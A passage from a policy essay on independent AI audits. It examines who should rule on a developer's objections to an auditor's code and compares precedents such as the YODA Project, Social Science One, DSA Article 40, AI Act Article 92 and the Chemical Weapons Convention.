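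Appeals could also correct a distorted record. In an earlier example, the developer blocked 12 of the 20 results that showed a problem and 8 of the 80 that didn't, so only 10% of the released results showed a problem. Suppose 10 of the 20 blocked programs really were unsafe, including 2 of the 12 whose results showed a problem and all 8 of the others. An arbiter who judged every case correctly would release the remaining 10 results, all of which show a problem. The public would then see 18 problems in 90 results, which is the true rate of 20%. But if auditors appealed only half of those 10 refusals because they hoped to be invited back, the public would see 13 problems in 85 results, or about 15%.

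The arbiter's smallest possible job is to check the developer's stated reason for a veto. If the developer says that the nursing program has no minimum group size, a competent programmer can confirm it in minutes. If the developer says that a result would expose a trade secret, it may have to show the secret to the arbiter, whose staff could leak it. Otherwise the developer takes no new risk, because it keeps the final decision. It also still learns the auditor's question. This arrangement is weak because a true reason can be trivial. Almost any program could leak something in principle, and this arbiter can't rule that the danger is too small to matter.

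### Proposals for AI

Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary that can see the whole evaluation and tell each side what it needs to know. For example, it could assure the developer that the auditor was keeping to the agreed scope, without showing the developer any test questions. This needs no new technology. They expect the difficulty to be political, because developers would have to give up some control. They add that the intermediary would have to be trustworthy and unbiased. It would also hold both sides' secrets, which would make it attractive to thieves.

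They also warn that a badly designed legal requirement for outside evaluation could reverse today's imbalance of power and seriously compromise the security of models. Developers may therefore become keener on an arbiter if audits become compulsory, because it could turn down reckless requests.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that outsiders should help decide who may test models already on the market. Companies can suspend researchers' accounts for breaking their usage rules, even if the researchers are looking for safety problems. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research. They found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies they examined.

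Under their proposal, universities, government bodies or civil society groups would approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would get its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse traced to them, which gives it a good reason to choose carefully. A company can cancel a misused key, but this remedy is weaker for audit code because the company can't take back a leaked secret. As a precedent, they cite the University of Michigan, which acts as the intermediary for independent access to Meta's social media data.

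Companies unwilling to share the decision could commit to an open appeals process, ideally with independent reviewers. They would publish their criteria, answer within a fixed time and give reasons. Longpre and colleagues also want companies to promise not to limit research on the grounds that it may be against the companies' interests. An arbiter for audit code would need the same rule, or a developer could argue that an embarrassing result is a kind of harm.

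Longpre and colleagues recognise that a company might work with only a few organisations or exclude its critics. They recommend letting the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government programme that shares computing and data with researchers, help choose the organisations.

More recent proposals come closer to having an arbiter rule on code. In *Attestable Audits*, the 2025 enclave design, a regulator and the auditor agree on the program, and the developer doesn't review it. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations for it, which Bucknall and colleagues see as an early form of the accreditation they propose for auditors. A developer could put accredited auditors on its list of trusted senders and stop reading their programs, but the accreditation body would have judged only the auditors, and a good auditor can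 still write a program that leaks information. None of these proposals lets an auditor appeal to a government AI institute when a developer rejects a particular program.

### The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act

The most detailed plan for taking such decisions away from companies concerns social media. Under the *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2023), a U.S. Senate bill that did not become law, researchers would apply to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds scientific research. The NSF would judge each project's scientific merit and decide which data the project needs. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, would assess the privacy and security risks and set safeguards. The platform would then have to provide the data.

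A platform could appeal on the grounds that it can't provide the data, that access would create significant weaknesses in its security or its users' privacy, or that the safeguards are inadequate. It couldn't object that the research might make it look bad. However, the bill covers only data that the platform can feasibly provide without undue burden, and a reluctant company could argue for a long time about whether the requested data meets that standard.

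The platform would appeal to the NSF and FTC, the same agencies that had approved the project, and no court could review their decision to approve or reject it. A platform might reasonably doubt that this appeal was neutral. Researchers would have a stronger position, because if a platform didn't hand over all the required data, they could ask a court to order it to, or ask the FTC to act. A platform that cut off a researcher partway through a project would have to notify the FTC, which would decide whether the researcher had broken the safeguards.

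The bill would also have the FTC, rather than the company, check each analysis for personal information and trade secrets before publication. In METR's work at OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies chose what to redact.

Some of the bill's features would suit AI audits poorly. It applies to platforms that have at least 50 million monthly US users and whose main business is showing people each other's posts along with advertisements, which leaves out most AI developers. Only researchers at American universities and nonprofits could apply, and only for noncommercial work, so an audit firm couldn't. The agencies would have to report approved projects to Congress each year but not rejected ones, so readers couldn't tell whether the arbiter itself was turning down awkward questions.

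Senators Chris Coons and Bill Cassidy reintroduced the bill on 1 December 2025, and the Senate sent it to a committee, according to the official record of the U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2025). *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (2026), from Coons's office, describes the same basic arrangement, in which the NSF approves proposals and companies must make the approved research possible. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027. In the European Union, national officials already rule on platforms' objections to similar requests.

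Beers and Toner cite the bill as an example of how a law could make AI developers comply with important research they would rather decline. A Stanford research center made a weaker proposal in 2023 comments to NTIA, the US telecommunications agency. NTIA reports that the center recommended mandatory access for researchers, mediated by the provider's consent. If that means the provider can refuse, it would keep its veto.

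### Whether neutral experts exist

OpenMined objected in 2023 that suitable intermediaries are very hard to find. If an auditor wants to combine data from a hospital and a bank, for example, the intermediary has to understand both healthcare and banking well enough to know which uses of the data are dangerous. But organisations that know these industries usually work in them, so they probably have a conflict of interest. Every additional party makes the search harder. OpenMined concluded that no intermediary could be both expert and neutral across all the areas of life that AI affects, and it proposed using secure enclaves instead.

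This is a good argument about pooling data from many organisations, which is what OpenMined was discussing. It is much weaker for an audit of one developer's model or log, because the arbiter has to understand only one company's secrets. OpenMined accepts that trusted intermediaries exist. Analysts at the US research data centers, for example, understand the confidential data they protect and have little stake in what visiting researchers find.

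AI has few neutral experts. A leading model's developer and its competitors employ many of the people who know which details of the model are valuable. Government AI institutes employ some experts, but the British and Singaporean institutes also test models themselves. An institute that ruled on another auditor's request could be helping an ally or a rival, and it would have trouble ruling impartially on its own requests.

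Dividing the work would help. Many computer security specialists can judge whether a program could send out more than it should, so a security firm with no AI clients could do that part. Before learning any auditor's question, the developer could give the arbiter a confidential list of facts to protect, such as the model's width. The social media bill divides the work in a similar way, with scientists judging the research and a consumer protection agency judging the risk.

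Neutral people could also be trained inside the company. One commenter pointed NTIA to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which places a team in every major bank in the city. Officials based at an AI developer could learn its systems without being on its payroll. But they might grow too friendly with the people they saw every day, so they would probably need to rotate.

### Johnson & Johnson gives Yale the decision

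Since 2014, Johnson & Johnson has let an outside group, the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project, decide on requests for confidential data from its clinical trials. *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing* (Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues, 2018) describes the project's first years. It is the partners' own account, written by people from both Yale and Johnson & Johnson.

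A researcher submits a proposal, and several Yale reviewers assess its scientific purpose and whether the data could answer the question. They don't see the researcher's name or funding. Johnson & Johnson also assesses the proposal without knowing who sent it, but reports only whether the data are ready, whether they contain the right variables and whether the company has already done a similar analysis. Yale makes the final decision and publishes both assessments.

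The company therefore learns the question but can't use it to refuse. It also can't single out researchers who have criticised it before, at least if the proposal doesn't reveal who they are. An AI developer could contribute its knowledge in the same way, by telling the arbiter which columns are sensitive and letting it decide.

By August 2018, Yale had received 100 requests for Johnson & Johnson data. It had approved 90 and rejected none. Another 8 had been withdrawn or closed, and 2 were awaiting revisions. Yale had asked for changes to 36 of the 100. Clinical Leader's *A Decade Of Data Sharing* (2025) reports that 431 proposals had been approved by January 2025 and that they had led to 157 publications.

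A record with no rejections overstates the access that researchers had. Before making a full request, they could ask about trials that weren't on the public list. They asked about 207 such trials, and 83 (40%) were unavailable. The most common reasons were that the trial was still running or had ended less than 18 months earlier (26 trials), that it was outside the agreed scope (25), that regulators hadn't yet approved the product (17), or that a partner company hadn't agreed to share (11). No trial was unavailable because the company couldn't adequately remove patients' identities, which is encouraging because privacy would have been an easy excuse.

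These limits mostly applied before anyone asked a question. Yale and Johnson & Johnson had agreed on the scope in advance, so the company couldn't withhold a trial because it was worried about a particular proposal. A fair count of refusals would still have to include the 83 trials.

Half of the inquiries got an answer within 15 days, but Ross and colleagues don't say how long a full request took. When one researcher asked for data from all 123 trials then on the list, Yale estimated that preparing it would take more than six months, and the researcher settled for the trials that were ready.

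Studies of the wider drug industry suggest long waits. For *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency*, Siebert, Gaba and colleagues (2022) sought data on 62 trials from companies and sharing platforms. They received data for only 10, after a median of 253 days, though the researchers' own legal reviews caused some of the delay. *Heterogeneity and Utility of Pharmaceutical Company Sharing of Individual-Participant Data Packages* covered 91 cancer drug trials from 16 companies and found a median wait of 123 days for access. An AI audit with a window of 20 business days would end long before then. Much of the waiting time probably went into contracts and removing patients' identities, and an AI developer could do comparable work once, before the first request arrived.

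The arrangement has practical limits too. Researchers work on a secure platform and can take away their analyses but not the data. In the early years, they found that the platform took a long time to learn and tended to close without warning. By August 2018, researchers had abandoned 19 of the 82 projects given access, because of other commitments or because they lacked the statistical skill to use the platform. Ross and colleagues report no case of anyone passing the data on.

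Future of Privacy Forum's *Data Sharing for Research* (2023) slightly overstates the case in saying that Johnson & Johnson can't restrict sharing for any reason and has no say in what researchers publish. The company helped set the scope, and it says that it makes the data accessible itself once Yale approves a request. It could delay access at that stage, though the long list of approved projects suggests that it usually hasn't.

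### Academics between Facebook and its researchers

Social Science One tried something similar with a less willing data provider. Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford announced the project in April 2018, weeks after news broke that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic's app.

King and Persily wanted to divide academics into two groups. A commission of senior academics would sign confidentiality agreements, find out what data Facebook had, and help choose what to release. The commission could then tell researchers about data they wouldn't have known to ask for. In exchange for this access, its members would give up the right to publish from the data. Other academics would apply to use the data and could publish their findings without Facebook's approval. Charitable foundations paid for the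 research, and the Social Science Research Council, a nonprofit, organised the peer review of proposals.

The academics who could approve projects had no power to make Facebook deliver the data. The council announced the first grants in April 2019, before the main dataset was ready. Facebook was worried about privacy law, and the dataset needed differential privacy on a scale that few people had attempted. In August 2019, the foundations said they would begin to wind down their support if Facebook didn't provide the data by the end of September. Facebook missed the deadline and released the dataset, which covered about 38 million shared web links, in February 2020. King and Persily wrote that they had expected the work to take two months, but it took twenty.

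In September 2021, The New York Times reported that the American data left out about half of Facebook's US users, the ones whose political leanings the company couldn't infer. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, had noticed that the figures didn't match a report Facebook had published on its most widely viewed content. Facebook apologised and attributed the omission to an error.

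A gap like this can badly mislead researchers, because people with clear political leanings probably see more political content. If false stories made up 2% of what the included half saw and 0.5% of what the missing half saw, the dataset would show 2% when the true rate was 1.25%. Peer review of the research proposals couldn't have caught this, because the fault was in the data. Neither the commission nor the researchers reported it for more than a year and a half.

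### Why one arrangement worked better

The table compares the two arrangements.

| | YODA, for Johnson & Johnson | Social Science One |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who paid | The company | Charitable foundations |
| Who appointed the decision-makers | Yale | King and Persily, with the research council running peer review |
| Could the company withhold data after approval? | Not under the agreement, but it prepared the data itself | In practice, yes |
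| What the public could read | Approved proposals, reviews, company assessments and counts of decisions | The awards and progress reports |

Social Science One failed even though its funding was independent. The foundations could threaten to withdraw their money, but Facebook didn't depend on it. Yale's reviewers approved nearly every request even though Johnson & Johnson funded the arrangement. The source of funding may still matter, because the company could end the arrangement, and the reviewers have never had to show that they would approve a request it badly wanted to stop. For AI audits, a levy on all developers would be safer than payments from the developer under audit.

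Published reasons helped Yale more than public complaints helped Social Science One. Anyone can read what the company wrote about a proposal, so a weak objection would embarrass the company. Some of Social Science One's academics complained publicly about the delays, but researchers had already lost the time.

The most important difference was probably that Johnson & Johnson had data ready to share. It had used standard formats for its trials since 2003 and had agreed which trials were in scope before researchers asked about them. Facebook promised data before it had worked out how to release them safely. Facebook also had more to fear, because researchers wanted to know whether its product was damaging democracy, while most of Johnson & Johnson's trials had already been through a regulator. Yale's record is therefore only modest evidence of how an AI developer would behave if an arbiter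 approved an audit that might find something new and damaging.

An AI developer could copy the more successful arrangement by loading its model or log into an enclave before any auditor submits a request, and by giving the arbiter the developer's usual power to approve auditors' code. If someone else ran the enclave and could keep it switched on, the developer could not withhold the data after losing an argument. The arbiter would also need a way to check that the log was complete. In the nursing audit, it could compare the number of applications in the log with the number the company had billed its clients for.

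## Deadlines, permitted grounds and duties to answer

If the developer neither approves nor refuses a request, the auditor loses time and the arbiter has no objection to overrule. The audit contract or a law therefore has to specify how long the developer may take to reply, which objections it may raise, and what happens if it doesn't reply.

### Starting the clock

The clock should start when the auditor submits the request, because the developer can't choose that moment. Otherwise the developer's staff could delay the start by leaving the request unopened or, if the clock starts only once they consider the request complete, by repeatedly finding something missing. Software could check first that the code runs on the mock data and names the assets it uses.

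The developer may have honest questions about the code, but if each question restarts a five-day review period, a developer can ask one every fifth day and never reach the deadline. A safer rule keeps the period running while the auditor replies, or lets the developer pause it once, for a day at most.

### Which objections count

With a deadline and no other rule, a reluctant developer would simply refuse sooner. The contract also has to limit the grounds for refusal to harms that the program itself could cause. For the nursing audit, they might look like this:

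| Objection | Does it count? | What the developer has to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The program returns figures for very small groups | Yes | The line that lacks a minimum size |
| It could reveal the model's design | Yes | The line that reads the design, and which fact it exposes |
| It uses data outside the agreement | Yes | The dataset and the clause that excludes it |
| It needs too much computing | Only above an agreed allowance | An estimate from a run on mock data |
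| The result could put customers off | No | Nothing, but the developer can publish a reply |

The developer should have to justify its objection, because it knows what its secrets are and the auditor doesn't. A reasonable standard is that it must describe a specific way the auditor's program could release a specific secret, though it need not prove that a leak would certainly happen. An objection that cites only "confidential information" would not meet this standard.

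A developer with a good objection should also have to offer an alternative that would let the auditor answer their question. Bucknall and colleagues consider auditors who need to know which version of a model they tested, when a detailed description might give away how the developer built it. The developer could instead label each version with an arbitrary code that reveals nothing else about it. They also describe a substitute that would often be too weak, in which an auditor can check whether a training set contains a particular item. That may be enough to find a copyright violation, but not to search the set for harmful material of unknown kinds. Someone other than the developer therefore has to judge whether an alternative is good enough.

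### When the developer doesn't answer

If silence counts as refusal, a developer can block an auditor's program by not responding. Under a deemed approval rule, silence counts as approval, so the developer has to act to stop the program. In EU merger law, for example, a merger counts as approved if the European Commission misses its deadline for deciding on it.

Unlike an unread merger file, an unread program might copy someone's secrets. Suppose the developer has one reviewer, who needs two hours per request, and a deadline of two working days. The reviewer can read eight requests in that time, so if a malicious auditor submits 30 at once, 22 run unread. If each program releases a number with three significant digits, or about 10 bits, the 22 programs could release 220 bits in total, which is less than one 256-bit encryption key. If each number is released at full machine precision, or 53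 bits, the total rises to 1,166 bits, enough for four keys.

Limits on output, the ban on internet connections and the cap on running time should apply to every program, including one approved by default, because they matter most when nobody reads the code. Even with these restrictions, a single rounded number could reveal the model's internal width. Approval by default should therefore cover only programs that can't access the model's weights or design, such as those that receive the application log or the model's decisions. The contract could also cap the number of pending requests, at eight in this example.

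For riskier programs, if the developer does not answer, the request could go to the arbiter. A person would still read the code, but the arbiter would decide without hearing from the developer.

A contract can deem a program approved once a deadline passes, but that doesn't make the program run. If the developer controls the server, the auditor may still have to go to court to get the result. An enclave could start the program automatically, but it would need proof of the time from a clock the developer can't set. An arbiter could provide that proof by sending the enclave a signed message when the deadline passes.

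### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The European Union has the most developed procedure of this kind, for research on very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), academics can get non-public data to study systemic risks, such as harm to elections or children. They apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator that supervises the platform. If the coordinator approves the researchers and the project, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" with a deadline for providing the data.

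The platform can't refuse a request outright, but it has 15 days to ask the coordinator to amend it, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*. It can do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if giving access would lead to significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. In either case, it must propose another means of access or other data that would serve the same purpose. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide.

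*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out how the coordinator should judge these objections. If a platform claims not to have the data, the coordinator considers whether the platform has substantiated the claim and whether the problem is permanent. If the platform claims a vulnerability, the coordinator weighs how likely and how severe the harm would be, and whether the planned safeguards already reduce it. Commercial concerns are a reason to change how the researchers get the data, for example by adding security requirements, but not an automatic ground for refusing access.

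The coordinator can ask either side for more information, but this doesn't change the deadline. If the answer is late or incomplete, the coordinator decides using the information it has. A platform therefore gains nothing by withholding details of its objection.

A platform that disagrees with the decision can ask for mediation, at its own expense. The coordinator doesn't have to take part, and either side can end the mediation at any time. If they don't agree, the coordinator's decision stands, although the platform can still go to court. The next table adds up the longest permitted times, counting five working days as a week and ignoring public holidays.

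| Step | Time allowed | Days since the application |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinator decides on the application | 80 working days | 112 |
| Platform asks for an amendment | 15 days | 127 |
| Coordinator decides on the amendment | 15 days | 142 |
| Platform asks for mediation | 5 working days | 149 |
| The two sides choose a mediator and begin | 20 working days | 177 |
| Mediation ends | 40 working days | 233 |

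Almost half of these 233 days pass before the platform has to do anything. The rules are also more lenient about the regulator's delays than the platform's. A platform that misses the 15-day deadline for requesting an amendment must provide the data by the date in the request, and it can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover if it breaks the law. A coordinator that needs more than 80 working days for the application only has to give its reasons and a new date.

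### How the first requests fared

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe their team's request for TikTok data on paid political content around the 2024 Romanian presidential election. The team filed it on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. The Irish regulator, which supervises TikTok, rejected it 114 days later, on 19 February 2026. The request had failed on five of seven points, including security, independence from commercial interests and the justification for the data.

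The team even failed to prove that its members were researchers, although they worked full time at two universities, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. Goanta and Iamnitchi take much of the blame. They prepared the request like a grant application, although it was a legal filing open to challenge in court. They also applied before the regulators published most of their guidance. They advise involving the university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the beginning.

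Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official quoted in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) said that no researcher had obtained access yet. In September, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reported on a conference talk in which Katrin Weller, of the German research institute GESIS, said that coordinators still hadn't approved any applications and were first questioning applicants over several rounds.

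Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) contradict this in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, writing that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using its access to investigate Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above search results. But AlgorithmWatch's press release describes only a request for the data, so the nonprofit had probably applied and was waiting.

Nearly eleven months after the portal opened, the part of the procedure that limits a platform's objections had apparently never been used. The delay so far has come from the regulators. Goanta and Iamnitchi point out that most of the work falls on the Irish authority, because most of the platforms have their EU base in Ireland. A deadline for AI developers would do little good if auditors first had to wait months for approval. Accrediting auditors in advance, once for many audits, would avoid most of that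 wait.

Platforms have some reason to expect enforcement. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data, a separate duty under Article 40. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that Republicans in the US Congress have presented the decision as censorship, so enforcing such duties against American companies also meets political opposition.

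### Data access without code approval

Article 40 governs access to data, and no one approves each program researchers run. The coordinator first checks the people, the project and the security arrangements. These conditions are much stricter than those for code review, because the researchers may handle the data directly. Once they have access, they can run one analysis after another without the repeated delays of code review, and the platform can't restrict their use of standard analytical tools unless the reasoned request allows it.

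The coordinator can require researchers to work in a secure processing environment, which the platform may operate. The operator must keep logs for checking all processing. The platform also learns the research topic and the data involved from the reasoned request, and the coordinator publishes both. So Article 40 limits the platform's power to refuse, but it does little to hide the researchers' suspicions from the platform.

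Researchers also have to describe the data they want before they see any. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that companies fear "fishing expeditions", while researchers warn that very precise requests would miss risks nobody has anticipated. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data to help with this, and researchers can also ask for data that isn't listed. According to Bruns, Weller said the catalogues have been superficial so far.

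The procedure will soon apply to OpenAI, a leading AI developer. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, with extra duties to meet by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine think ordinary chats might also be covered, as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but this is unsettled. A commercial audit firm still couldn't use the procedure, because researchers must belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests. The procedure also wouldn't cover the shortlisting model in the nursing example, which isn't a platform or a search engine.

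### What binds AI developers now

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act goes further than the DSA in covering the model itself. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents don't settle whether it complies with the Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Office can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

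Before formally requesting access, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the period for providing access, and the possible fines. A developer that intentionally or negligently fails to give access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026.

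Article 92 doesn't specify whether a developer may read the evaluators' programs before they run, how long that review could take, or what the developer could object to. The Act leaves the detailed arrangements for evaluations to separate Commission rules, which would be a natural place to answer these questions. Meanwhile, a developer still reading code when the access period ended would risk a fine, so the period works as an indirect deadline. But only the Commission can set it, and a private auditor whose request has stalled has no claim under Article 92.

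The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker because it is voluntary and its reported terms don't cover review of an auditor's code. A company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor under a contract that lets the company reject any program at any time.

Auditors' own standards don't fill this gap. The conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter concern independence and openness, and METR's right to disclose Anthropic's redactions helps only after the work is done. The EU's code of practice provides 20 business days, but a developer could spend many of them reviewing an auditor's code. The appeals process that Longpre and colleagues proposed comes closest, because it has a fixed time limit, but it was meant for suspended accounts.

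For now, an auditor who wants a deadline for code review has to negotiate one. The best time is before signing, when the developer doesn't yet know what the auditor will ask. This December may be a good moment, because the six companies in the accord need auditors by the end of the month.

### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Arms inspectors have faced a harder version of this problem. A country accused of making chemical weapons may have real military or commercial secrets in the same building. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, any member can demand a challenge inspection of a site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless the treaty's executive council considers it frivolous or abusive and votes to stop it, by a three-quarters majority, within 12 hours.

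The inspected state's deadlines then run from the inspectors' arrival in the country. If the state objects to the inspectors' requested boundary around the site, it must propose another within 24 hours. It must bring the inspectors to the site within 36 hours. The two sides may negotiate the boundary for another 72 hours, but the state must give access inside the requested boundary no later than 108 hours (four and a half days) after arrival.

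The state can protect its secrets during the visit through what is called managed access. It can remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present, much as a developer might limit a program to answering True or False. It can also ask the inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random. But if it gives less than full access, it has to make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern by other means and to show that whatever it withheld is unrelated to the accusation. The developer would likewise have to prove its objection and offer an alternative.

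The treaty has a counterpart to code review. When inspectors arrive, the inspected state may examine their equipment and exclude anything that isn't on an approved list or lacks authenticating papers. This check doesn't extend the deadlines.

Four days would be long enough to move incriminating material, so within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival the state must begin recording all vehicles that leave the site. An AI developer could tamper with the log or the model much faster. The equivalent safeguard would be to give the arbiter a hash of both before the developer sees the audit request, so that any later change could be detected.

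The Convention is better evidence that governments will accept such terms than that the terms work. In the treaty's first 25 years, no member asked for a challenge inspection. Members have held practice inspections, but a member that volunteers for one has little reason to stall. The treaty's inspectors are also international officials whom the state lets into the building, whereas a privacy-preserving auditor never sees the model or the data.

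### A contested request, day by day

Suppose the company in the nursing example has a contract with the auditor that gives the company two working days to approve a request or object. The auditor then has one day to reply, and an arbiter has two days to rule. If the company doesn't respond, programs that return figures about individual clients go to the arbiter instead of running by default.

The auditor asks for the gap between younger and older nurses' shortlisting rates at each of 40 hospital groups.

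| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Monday, 9:00 | The arbiter already has a hash of the log. The auditor submits the program, and the software sends a receipt to the company and the arbiter. |
| Tuesday, 14:00 | The company asks why the program divides nurses at 55. The clock keeps running, and the auditor doesn't have to answer, because the age has no bearing on safety. |
| Wednesday, 9:00 | The company objects just before its deadline. The program would reveal its clients' hiring results, and some hospital groups have only a few older nurses. It offers a single national figure. |
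| Thursday, 9:00 | The auditor accepts both objections but rejects the national figure. The revised program skips any hospital group with fewer than ten nurses in either age group, and returns only the number of hospital groups with a gap above five points. |
| Next Monday, 9:00 | The arbiter approves the revised program, and it runs. |

The arbiter can accept the company's objections and still reject its alternative. In the earlier example, the national figure hid a 50-point gap at the only hospital group above the limit. The revised program would return 1, the number of hospital groups above the limit. That result doesn't name the client, and a whole number from 0 to 40 carries at most 5.4 bits of information.

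The dispute took five working days. With a day to write each request, an uncontested round takes up to three days and a contested one takes six. An auditor with 15 working days could therefore complete five uncontested rounds, but only two if the company contested everything. To remove this incentive to object, the contract could extend the auditor's deadline by the three days each dispute adds. It could also require the company to pay the arbiter when an objection fails, a milder version of the DSA's rule that platforms pay for mediation.

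An extension doesn't help if the company releases a new model in the meantime. The contract would have to require the company either to delay the release until the arbiter had ruled or to announce at launch that an audit question was still open.
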